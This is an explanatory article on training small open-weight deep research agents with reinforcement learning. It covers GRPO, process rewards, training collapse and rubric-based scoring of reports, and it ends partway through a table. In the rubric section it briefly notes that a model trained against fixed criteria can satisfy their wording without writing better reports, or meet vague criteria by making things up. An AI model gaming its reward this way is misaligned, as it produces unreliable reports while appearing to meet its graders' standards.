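# Training small open-weight models to do deep research with reinforcement learning

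## What is a deep research agent, and what are the small open ones?

A deep research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching for documents, reading some of them, searching again based on what it finds, and then writing an answer or a report with citations. The best-known example is deep research, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI launched in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports that the feature takes 5 to 30 minutes per request to do research that would take a person many hours. Google, xAI and Perplexity offer similar products.

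Those products run on models that the companies have not released. Since early 2025, university groups and some companies have also trained deep research agents from much smaller models, with roughly 2 to 35 billion parameters, and made them available for anyone to download. Most of these small agents learned to search at least partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive.

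An older technique, retrieval-augmented generation, also gives a language model documents to work from. The system runs a search on the user's question, and the model answers using the results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such systems typically retrieve once and generate once, so the model can't improve on a poor first search. A deep research agent chooses its own searches, so it can handle questions where the second query depends on the results of the first.

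### One attempt, step by step

Take an invented question about an invented person: how tall is the lighthouse nearest to the birthplace of the botanist Edda Varnholt?

The agent starts with a "thought", a passage of working text that sets out what to do next. It has to find the birthplace first, because it needs that to identify the lighthouse. The agent then writes a search request, "Edda Varnholt botanist born", and the search tool returns ten results, each with a title, a web address and a line or two of text. One is a university obituary, and another is a family-tree page about a different Edda Varnholt. The agent requests the obituary, which gives the botanist's birthplace as the fishing village of Skarvik.

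The agent's second search is for lighthouses near Skarvik. A tourist site gives the height as 31 metres, but the coastal authority's register of lights gives it as 28. The agent opens the register and finds that the tower is 28 metres tall and its lamp stands 31 metres above the sea. It answers 28 metres, citing the obituary for the birthplace and the register for the height.

Researchers call one such complete attempt a rollout or a trajectory. The language model only writes text. A surrounding program scans that text for a request in an agreed format, runs the search or fetches the page, adds the result to the text so far, and passes everything back to the model to continue. *WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle as rounds of thought, action and observation, a pattern known as ReAct that most of the small agents share. The cycle ends when the model writes a final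 answer or uses up its tool-call budget, the maximum number of searches and page visits the developers allow.

Agents differ in the tools they have. WebDancer can only search and visit pages. Tongyi DeepResearch, a later agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, can also run Python code, search Google Scholar and open files. Some agents rely on a second model to read pages for them. In WebDancer, a second language model reads the page and passes on a summary. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate reading agent that works through a long page segment by segment and stops when the rest looks unpromising. An agent's advertised size may therefore leave out a helper model it depends on.

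### Sizes, windows and ways of training

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion. At the common precision of two bytes each, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end graphics card. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit). *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 30.5 billion parameters that uses 3.3 billion per token, which model names abbreviate as 30B-A3B. Such a model needs enough memory for all 30 billion parameters but does only about as much computation per token as a 3-billion-parameter model.

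A model has open weights when its developer lets others download the parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and train it further. The developer may still withhold the training data and code used to make it.

The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once. The question, the thoughts, the search results and the pages must all fit in it, and web pages are long. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a test of search agents, has a collection of 100,195 documents that average about 32,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, sixteen of them would fill a window of 128,000 tokens. One remedy is to give the model summaries instead of full pages. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and condenses the agent's entire history. When the window fills past a set level, another model reduces the history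 to a short record of which claims the agent has verified, which it has found contradicted and which still need checking. The agent then continues from that record in a fresh window.

An agent's base model is the existing model that its training starts from. For most of the small agents, this is a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A base model can already read and reason, but it has had little or no practice with searches that take dozens of steps. Developers have two main ways to give it that practice.

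Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example rollouts token by token, so it needs good examples. These now come mostly from a stronger "teacher" model. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a set of questions itself, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely, so the scoring has to be reliable. Many projects start with supervised fine-tuning because a model without it succeeds so rarely on hard questions that its scores would provide almost no information.

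### From WebGPT to DR Tulu 2

Search agents of this kind go back at least to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team built a text-only web browser, recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using it to answer questions, and trained versions of GPT-3 to imitate them. They also tried reinforcement learning, but gained more by having the model write up to 64 answers and using a second model, trained on human preferences, to pick the best.

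Reinforcement learning was central to OpenAI's deep research, released in February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (2025), the model used it to learn to search, click, scroll and interpret files, training on browsing tasks that included some with known answers and automatic grading. OpenAI did not publish the method in detail, and others began trying to work it out openly. In March 2025, *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to query a stored text collection. In April, Zheng and colleagues trained DeepResearcher on the live web.

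Alibaba's Tongyi Lab then produced a line of agents. WebDancer, in May, combined fine-tuning on stronger models' rollouts with reinforcement learning. In July, *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) used training questions with deliberately blurred clues, such as "in the early 2010s" instead of an exact date. Tongyi DeepResearch, whose technical report dates from October, added an earlier training stage on large amounts of synthetic agent data.

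All of these open agents were trained mainly on questions with short, checkable answers. DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the University of Washington and other partners, appeared in November 2025. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) present it in *DR Tulu* as the first open model trained directly to write long, cited answers to open-ended questions.

The agents of spring 2026 were trained in different ways. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent by reinforcement learning inside a local store of about 32 million web pages. In *OpenSeeker-v2*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30B-A3B model on 10,600 examples, without reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues trained QUEST, a family of models from 2 to 35 billion parameters, for both fact-finding and report-writing. DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter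 agent, followed on 1 December 2026 and was trained entirely in simulated search environments, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*.

### Short answers and reports

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes "deep search", which is finding a specific piece of information, from "deep research", which is writing long analytical reports from many sources. Much of the literature calls both deep research, but the difference determines how the results can be scored.

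A short-answer task has one brief answer, such as the height of a lighthouse, and the grader only has to compare the agent's answer with the known one. A report task asks an open question, and the answer is a long text with citations. There is no single correct report, so graders use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Another language model, called the judge model, usually scores how well the report meets each criterion.

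Li and colleagues sort short-answer tasks into three levels of difficulty. Questions on the lowest level need at most one simple search. The middle level consists of "multi-hop" questions, such as the lighthouse question, in which each fact leads plainly to the next. Li and colleagues estimate that standard multi-hop questions typically take an agent only one or two rounds. Questions on the highest level have no obvious starting point. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reproduces an example from BrowseComp, a set of such questions: name a 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father spent more than thirty years in law enforcement. Each clue fits many people, so the agent has to guess which clue will narrow the search fastest and give up on guesses that lead nowhere.

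The table describes the benchmarks, or public sets of test tasks, on which developers most often report results for the small agents.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA and similar sets (2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, Bamboogle) | Short answer | Multi-hop questions that join two or more facts; HotpotQA's come from Wikipedia |
| GAIA | Short answer | 466 practical questions at three levels of difficulty, calling for reasoning, browsing and other tools |
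| xbench-DeepSearch | Short answer | Questions that take many rounds of searching on the open web |
| BrowseComp | Short answer | 1,266 questions whose answers are very hard to find but easy to check |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Short answer | 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents |
| FinSearchComp | Short answer | Financial questions that require finding market or company data |
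| Mind2Web 2 | Longer answer with checkable facts | Search tasks with explicit requirements, which the answer must meet and back with citations |
| DeepResearch Bench | Report | General research questions, scored for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Report | Questions that call for a synthesis of scientific papers, with separate scores for citations |
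| HealthBench | Report | Health questions, with points deducted for harmful responses |
| ResearchQA | Report | Scholarly questions from 75 fields, with questions and rubrics taken from survey articles |

The benchmarks also differ in their search environment, meaning the documents and search tool an agent works with. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) classes xbench-DeepSearch as an open-web benchmark, for which the agent searches the live internet. In BrowseComp-Plus, every agent searches the same stored documents. To build that collection, Chen and colleagues had 14 students spend more than 400 hours checking that the documents supported the answers.

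### Why people want small open agents

The most obvious reason to use a small open agent is cost. Shao and colleagues put the price of answering one ScholarQA-CS2 question at about $1.80 with OpenAI's deep research and $0.0019 with DR Tulu. At those rates, 100,000 questions would cost $180,000 with OpenAI's system and $190 with DR Tulu. DR Tulu's final reinforcement learning run took 27,000 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs, but anyone who downloads the finished model avoids that expense.

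Privacy is another reason to use a small model. Xie and colleagues suggest that organisations could run the smallest QUEST models on their own machines for sensitive work such as biomedical research and legal analysis. The protection is only partial, because an agent on a local machine still sends its queries to an outside search engine, and a query can reveal a good deal about a patient or a lawsuit. QUEST as Xie and colleagues set it up also sends its search history to GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, for condensing. A user who wants to keep all data in-house has to replace both the search engine and GPT-5-mini. Some agents, such as DR Tulu, make that fairly easy. Its tools are swappable components, as infoDOCKET's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence Releases Ai2 DR Tulu* (2025) explains, so a user can connect a private document collection in place of web search.

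Small open agents appeal to researchers mainly because they can inspect and repeat the training, though projects differ in how much they release. Alibaba released the weights of Tongyi DeepResearch, but a comparison by Du and colleagues has a question mark for its number of training examples. Du's group released all the training data for its first OpenSeeker and announced the release of the weights for the second version. Shao and colleagues published data, code and models for DR Tulu, and Xie and colleagues did the same for QUEST.

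Even then, an outsider may not be able to repeat everything. DR Tulu's example rollouts came from GPT-5, and a version of GPT-4.1-mini scored the reports it wrote during reinforcement learning. Anyone can reuse the stored rollouts, but repeating the reinforcement learning requires a judge model that only OpenAI can supply and commercial search services whose results change from week to week. With DR Tulu 2, Ai2 has released the simulated search environments along with the model, so others can rerun the searches without a commercial search engine.

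## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to search?

Most developers who train search agents by reinforcement learning use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it, according to *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek developed GRPO and first used it to train models on mathematics.

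### One training step

Search-R1 shows a simple version of the procedure. The training program takes a question with a known answer, and the model writes a group of rollouts for it, often 4 to 16. The model picks each token partly at random, so the rollouts differ. On the lighthouse question, the model might open the coastal authority's register in one rollout and stop at the tourist site in another.

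Jin and colleagues told the model only what format to use. It should reason first, put each search query between one pair of markers, and put the final answer between another. They gave no advice on how to search because they wanted to see what training alone would produce. Each query returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a short correction and the model tries again.

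When a rollout ends, the program compares its answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. This is an outcome reward, so a good search earns nothing in itself. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

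Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and $r_i$ and $A_i$ are the reward and advantage of rollout $i$. The other two terms are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the lighthouse question and two of them end with the correct 28 metres. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Everything the model wrote in a rollout, from the first thought to the answer, receives that rollout's advantage. If only one of the eight rollouts were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

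The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to increase an objective. The version that Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, use can be written as:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ c_{i,t}A_i\big)\right]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over training questions.
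- $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in the whole group of rollouts. The sum runs over every rollout $i$ and every token $t$ that the model wrote in it.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current model gives to token $t$, after everything before it in the rollout, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the rollout.
- $c_{i,t}$ is the same ratio after clipping, which holds it between a lower limit $1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$ and an upper limit $1+\epsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$. Zhao and colleagues set these limits to 0.8 and 1.28.
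- The min function takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values.

Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. Suppose a correct rollout contains the search word "register", which the model chose with a probability of 10%. Raising that probability increases the objective only until it reaches 12.8%. In a wrong rollout, lowering the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 8%. These limits matter because one batch of rollouts usually supplies several updates. Zhao and colleagues collect rollouts on 32 questions and then update the model twice, on 16 questions each time, so by the second update the model already differs from the one that wrote the rollouts. Jin and colleagues' objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

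Much of the text in a rollout comes from the search tool. The sum has to exclude those tokens, or training would also make the model more or less likely to write out Wikipedia passages. When Jin and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 43.1% accuracy across seven benchmarks with the retrieved text excluded from the sum and 34.3% with it included.

They ran that test with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a second trained model to estimate the advantages. Lin and colleagues point out that this second model often doubles the memory that training needs, and GRPO does not use one. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps while PPO stayed stable.

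The 43.1% compares with 30.4% for ordinary retrieval-augmented generation and 27.6% for a model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning but no search engine. For the first hundred or so steps, the search-trained model's responses got shorter as it dropped filler words, then grew longer as it learned to search more often. *ReSearch* (2025), which appeared in the same month as Search-R1, also taught a model to search without any examples of reasoning, using GRPO.

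Exact match is a crude test, since "28 m" scores zero if the stored answer is "28 metres". Many projects use F1, a measure of word overlap, but it would give the wrong answer "31 metres" half marks. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a cheap judge model to compare the two answers instead, and its 7-billion-parameter agent learned much better than with F1. The cheap judge's verdicts matched those of a stronger judge 97.6% of the time. An extra reward for correct formatting, which many projects include, made almost no difference.

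### When every rollout gets the same score

If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the question, although the rollouts use as much compute as any others.

Coelho and colleagues calculate how often a question gives no signal because all its rollouts score the same. If the model answers the question correctly with probability $p$ and writes $K$ rollouts, this happens with probability $p^K + (1-p)^K$. With four rollouts, the probability is 12.5% for a question the model gets right half the time and 66% for one it gets right a tenth of the time.

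The usual remedy is to discard such questions. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, draws extra questions at each step and drops the ones whose rollouts all score alike. Before training, Wan and colleagues had the starting model attempt each question 256 times and kept those it answered correctly between 2.5% and 10% of the time, or up to 50% for an easier set. That left 5,512 questions.

Coelho and colleagues argue that discarding questions is wasteful because a question's difficulty changes as the model changes. Their program holds a pool of 10,000 questions. At each step it draws 64, collects four rollouts on each, and updates the model on up to 32 questions that had mixed results. Those questions leave the pool, and the rest stay for another try.

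The tests of this "recycling" used models that had already been through a short round of supervised fine-tuning, with about 84,500 rollouts for each method. The scores are averages over seven short-answer benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.2 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, 32 questions per step | 64.9 | 68.7 |
| 64 questions per step, no recycling | 64.1 | 69.7 |
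| 64 questions per step, with recycling | 66.0 | 71.3 |

The last two rows differ only in the recycling, so recycling adds 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. That is modest compared with the total gain from reinforcement learning, but it requires no extra rollouts. By the end of training, about three quarters of the questions the model was learning from had earlier given no signal.

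Around 40% of the recovered questions had been too easy, with the model getting them right on every attempt before it later began to miss some. Chance also plays a part, because four attempts at a moderately difficult question can easily all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts per question, fewer questions needed recovering, but training took twice the compute to reach the same final accuracy.

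### Rewarding the answer or the steps

An outcome reward treats all the steps in a rollout alike. In some of the six wrong rollouts on the lighthouse question, the model may have found the birthplace with a well-chosen query and failed only at the end, by relying on the tourist site. GRPO would then discourage that query along with the mistake. Process rewards are meant to avoid this by scoring individual steps. Zhao and colleagues studied three such methods, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO.

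*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which compares single actions as well as whole rollouts. It finds states that several rollouts reached and compares the actions taken next. Suppose three rollouts have all found the village of Skarvik, and only the one that then opens the register ends with the right answer. Opening the register gets a positive advantage at that point, and the other two actions get negative ones. The method needs no extra rollouts. Zhao and colleagues' version uses text similarity to decide which states count as the same, and gives the final reward less weight at steps further from the end.

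IGPO rewards a search for making the correct answer more likely. After each step $t$, the program looks up the probability that the model would now give to the known answer, and the step earns the change in its logarithm:

$$r_t = \log \pi_\theta(\mathrm{answer} \mid h_t, a_t) - \log \pi_\theta(\mathrm{answer} \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability, $h_t$ is the history of the rollout up to step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action at that step. If opening the register raises the probability of "28 metres" from 2% to 40%, the reward for that step is log 20, or about 3.0. A search that leaves the probability unchanged gets a reward of zero. The final answer has a separate reward based on word overlap.

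Tree-GRPO picks a point partway through a rollout, has the model continue from there more than once, and compares the continuations. They share everything before the branch, so any difference in their results comes from what the model did afterwards. The method adds together two advantages, one relative to the other branches of the same tree and one relative to all rollouts on the question.

### A controlled comparison

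The published tests of these methods used different documents, questions and settings, so the reported gains are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt all three methods, along with Search-R1's outcome reward, in one codebase. Their standard run trained Qwen3-8B on 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with eight rollouts per question and at most four rounds of searching per rollout. They tested the trained models on 4,125 questions from five benchmarks and scored the answers by exact match.

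The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 and many later projects use lacks 295,331 of the documents that the three question sets list as evidence. So for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, the agent can't find the evidence however well it searches.

With the outcome reward, those questions affect training only when some of their eight rollouts succeed and others fail, since otherwise all the advantages are zero. The model answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once. All eight rollouts were correct on 831 of these. The other 866, about 10% of the training set, had mixed results, so the training may well have rewarded guesses from memory. The three process-reward methods had between 698 and 890 questions with mixed results.

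Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained all four methods. They also tried dropping the 3,321 questions, which left about 5,700. The table gives average scores, all measured with the repaired collection. The middle column shows a range because they ran that experiment with both collections.

| Method | Original collection, all questions | Answerable questions only | Repaired collection, all questions |
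|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward (Search-R1) | 43.7 | 45.8–46.1 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 45.8–46.0 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 46.8–47.9 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.0–44.9 | 44.6 |

Repairing the collection raised scores by 2 to 6 points. For the outcome reward and IGPO, the gain exceeded the 4.9 points separating the best and worst methods on the repaired collection. The unanswerable questions seem to have harmed training, because every method scored higher after training on the 5,700 answerable questions than on all 9,000 (middle column). The gaps in the collection also hid differences between methods. When Zhao and colleagues trained and tested on the original documents, all four methods scored within 1.1 points of one another.

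They then compared the rewards across three models and two formats for writing a search request: Hermes, a structured format that the Qwen developers had already used in training, and Search-R1's pair of markers.

| Model and format | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | **49.5** | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | **45.2** | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
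| Qwen3-8B, markers | 42.4 | **45.4** | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, markers | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | **41.3** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, markers | **45.5** | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The plain outcome reward scored highest in three of the five settings, though in two of those it led by less than a point. IGPO's scores varied most, perhaps because a weaker model's own probabilities are a poor guide to whether a search helped. Changing only the format shifted the outcome reward's score by 7 points on Qwen3-8B.

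When scores are this close, a minor setting can change the ranking. In the fourth row the outcome reward is third, but when Zhao and colleagues collected rollouts on 64 questions at a time instead of 32, its score rose to 44.9 and it came first. The results therefore show only that the added complexity of process rewards brings no dependable gain on these tasks, not that outcome rewards are better.

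Some trained agents gave better answers without writing better queries. Zhao and colleagues took rollouts by the trained Qwen3-8B agents on 2,000 fresh questions and, at each step, had the untrained model write the next query from the same history. They then measured recall, the share of the supporting documents that a query retrieves. Three of the four trained agents had lower recall than the untrained model, although for IGPO the difference was only half a point. The agent trained with the outcome reward scored 37.2% against 41.7%, but its queries also retrieved fewer documents it had already seen. GiGPO raised recall from 40.0% to 49.6% and searched less. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its discounting of rewards at earlier steps, which favours short rollouts. IGPO rewards every useful step. Its agent searched the most, and 40% of what it retrieved repeated earlier results.

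A larger tool-call budget did not help either. Allowing more searches at test time than in training added about half a point at most. Training with a larger budget made three of the four methods worse. The score of the method trained with the outcome reward, for example, fell from 49.5 with 4 rounds of searching to 43.3 with 32. With 32 allowed, the agent used only 5.4 searches on average according to Zhao and colleagues' detailed results, or about 8 according to their main text. They note that questions of this kind rarely need more than 8.

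More varied training questions made training steadier but did not raise the final scores. In most runs, performance peaked in the first half and then declined, so it mattered when training was stopped.

These results all come from agents of 7 and 8 billion parameters that searched a local copy of Wikipedia for short answers. Zhao and colleagues could not afford to repeat about 100 training runs with a commercial web search service. A process reward might help more on tasks that take fifty searches, where one final score covers many more decisions.

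### Why training collapses

Researchers have studied why GRPO training can fail suddenly. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of Qwen2.5 with Search-R1's method, and the reward fell to zero within 300 steps in all four. They trace this to updates that should make correct responses more likely but can leave their probability unchanged or even lower it. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) had already described this problem in models without tools.

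The worked example shows how this can start. If all eight rollouts begin with the same good query, the two correct ones push its probability up by 1.73 each and the six wrong ones push it down by 0.58 each. These pushes cancel, so the query's probability doesn't increase. In practice the downward push can be stronger, because wrong rollouts that contain improbable text have an outsized effect on the update. Deng and colleagues found that by step 140 about 60% of wrong rollouts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct one. Retrieved text adds to the problem because a model gives lower probabilities to what it writes after reading unfamiliar material.

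The collapse went through three phases. At first the reward rose while the probability of correct rollouts stayed flat. From about step 60 that probability slowly declined, but the reward kept rising and so gave little warning of the collapse. After about step 120 the probability dropped sharply, the updates became very large, and the model began to write nonsense.

To prevent the collapse, Deng and colleagues add a penalty when an update lowers the probability of an action in a rollout that did at least as well as its group's average. A penalty weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse by about 20 steps, but a weight of 0.2 prevented it. The 7-billion-parameter base model then averaged 48.0% on Search-R1's seven benchmarks, compared with 35.0% for ordinary GRPO at its best point before collapse and 43.1% for PPO. Much of PPO's advantage in Jin and colleagues' experiments may therefore have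 come from its stability.

An agent can also deteriorate without any crash. *RAGEN* (2025) had already reported that reasoning degrades when agents train over many turns, and Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe one form of this as "template collapse". The model's thoughts still vary in wording, but they no longer depend on the question. Developers usually watch for trouble by tracking entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. Wang and colleagues split the total variety into two parts:

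$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

If $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the reasoning, the overall variety of the reasoning, $H(Z)$, is the sum of $H(Z \mid X)$ and $I(X;Z)$. $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety among attempts at one input, which the usual measures track. $I(X;Z)$ is how much the reasoning depends on the input, and it can fall to zero while $H(Z \mid X)$ stays high. To detect this, Wang and colleagues use the model's own probabilities to check which of 64 inputs a passage of reasoning best fits. After a full collapse, when the reasoning no longer depends on the input, the match is right only 1.6% of the time, the same as chance.

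Wang and colleagues blame terms that many developers add to the objective to keep the model close to its starting point and its output varied. These terms act equally on every question. When the rollouts on a question all score about the same, the advantages are close to zero, so the added terms dominate the update. Training only on the questions with the most varied rewards improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. Wang and colleagues did not focus on search agents, and the objectives used by Zhao, Coelho and their colleagues omit these terms.

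Stale rollouts are another possible cause. Wan and colleagues replaced GRPO with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each reward with the average of the others and makes only one update before collecting new rollouts. Their agent scored higher, and they credit the fresh rollouts because removing GRPO's normalisations made no clear difference. Zhao and colleagues' results only partly support this. When they increased the number of updates per batch from 2 to 32, the outcome reward fell from 49.5 to 43.1 on Qwen3-8B but showed no consistent decline on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Wan and colleagues used. The two results may be compatible, since Zhao and colleagues never tried a single update per batch.

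### Longer rollouts

The agents in these experiments searched a few times per question. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to make up to 75 rounds of tool calls within a 128,000-token context window. The agent works with both images and text. It was trained first with supervised fine-tuning on about 27,000 examples, then with the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO.

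Raising the limits alone did not work well. At the start, the agent was too weak to use a large budget, so it produced long failures that used a lot of compute, and its reward rose very slowly. Later, its entropy dropped sharply and it kept repeating a narrow set of search strategies, though its reward was still below what it could reach.

Tai and colleagues responded with three measures. For the first five training steps, a stronger model rated each token in the agent's imperfect rollouts, which gave the agent more to learn from than a single final score. They set the budget at 25 rounds for those five steps, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. When entropy fell and the reward stopped rising, they went back to an earlier saved version of the model and resumed training with a bonus for varied output and smaller updates.

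Training ran for only 25 steps because long rollouts are slow to collect. Each step used 512 rollouts, which took an average of 14.8 minutes to collect at first and 25.3 minutes later. The average number of tool calls per rollout rose from 14.3 to 21.7, far below the limit of 75. Wrong rollouts used more calls than correct ones at every step.

The evidence for gradually increasing the number of rounds is weaker than the evidence for the difficulties. An agent allowed 75 rounds from the start did no better early on than one allowed 25, and then got worse. But the stronger model's guidance continued throughout that run, and a 25-round run with prolonged guidance also declined, so the larger limit may not have caused the decline.

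Unlike the agents in Zhao and colleagues' study, the finished agent benefited from a large budget at test time. On BrowseComp-V3, a hard benchmark that combines images and web browsing, it scored 35.7% with 50 rounds and 42.3% with 75.

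## How can a long report be scored well enough to train on?

The experiments described so far reward an agent for matching a known answer, but a report has no such answer to match. For example, two good reports on whether a small harbour authority should replace its lighthouse lamps with LEDs could make opposite recommendations, cite different sources and have almost no sentences in common.

Developers use a judge model to score the report against a rubric. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system card for deep research already described training on open-ended tasks graded this way. It is hard to write criteria that remain useful through thousands of training steps. A model that trains against a fixed list can learn to satisfy the wording of the criteria without writing better reports. The list may also leave out important facts that its writer didn't know.

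### From criteria to a reward

Shao and colleagues calculate the rubric score for DR Tulu as:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathrm{Judge}(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the report, and $r_k$ is one of $K$ criteria with weight $w_k$. The judge gives a mark of 1, 0.5 or 0 for how far the report fits the criterion. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so fitting it lowers the score. A report on the lighthouse lamps might receive these marks:

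| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Weight × mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| States how much energy the LEDs save | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Compares how far out at sea each lamp is visible | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Covers the effect on the historic lens | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies long passages from its sources | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The total is 3 and the positive weights add up to 6, so the score is 0.5. Without the copying, it would be 4/6, or 0.67. GRPO then compares the scores of rollouts for the same question, as it does when answers are scored right or wrong.

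A report's score is only as good as the criteria used to grade it. Shao and colleagues distinguish vague criteria, such as "the response should discuss benchmarks", from assertive ones, which name the benchmarks. A report can satisfy a vague criterion by mentioning the topic in passing or by making something up. When a language model wrote criteria from memory, only 22% were assertive, compared with 56% when it read search results first.

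### DR Tulu's evolving rubrics

DR Tulu's training starts from criteria based on a search and adds new ones as the agent changes. Shao and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics. It works as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches for the question itself and retrieves the top ten results. A language model reads them and writes the initial criteria, which stay in force for the whole run.
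2. At each training step, the agent writes eight rollouts on each of 32 questions.
3. For each question, the rubric-writing model receives all eight rollouts, with their search results, and the existing criteria. It writes up to five new criteria that separate the better reports from the worse, or none if the existing ones already do so. Positive criteria describe strengths or newly found facts, and negative ones describe faults.
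4. The judge model marks the eight reports on the initial and the added criteria, and GRPO updates the agent.
5. The program deletes any added criterion on which all eight reports received the same mark. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps the top five for the next time the question comes up.

The ranking favours criteria that split the group evenly. The marks have a standard deviation of 0.5 if four of the eight lighthouse reports cover the historic lens, but 0.33 if only one does.

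The rubric-writing model has an advantage over the agent because it can compare eight attempts and everything they retrieved. If the agent finds a coastal authority's trial of the range of LED lamps in one attempt, the trial's result can become a criterion for all eight reports and for later attempts at the same question.

Shao and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B on about 9,000 questions that call for reports. Roughly 5,000 were real user queries on general and scientific subjects, and the other 4,000 came from an existing dataset that included initial rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria, although an appendix lists the smaller GPT-4.1-mini for the initial ones. GPT-4.1-mini judged the reports. The final run took 4,000 steps over 70 days. More hardware would not have shortened it, because the search services limited how fast the agent could send requests.

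### How much the choice of rubric matters

Shao and colleagues compared ways of writing a fixed rubric by training for 500 steps with each, using only scientific questions and no evolving criteria. One way was a general rubric, which used the same short list of qualities, such as thoroughness and coherence, for every question. Another was closed-book rubrics, which a language model wrote for each question without looking anything up.

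| Training | Average | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.7 | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| General rubric | 54.8 | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
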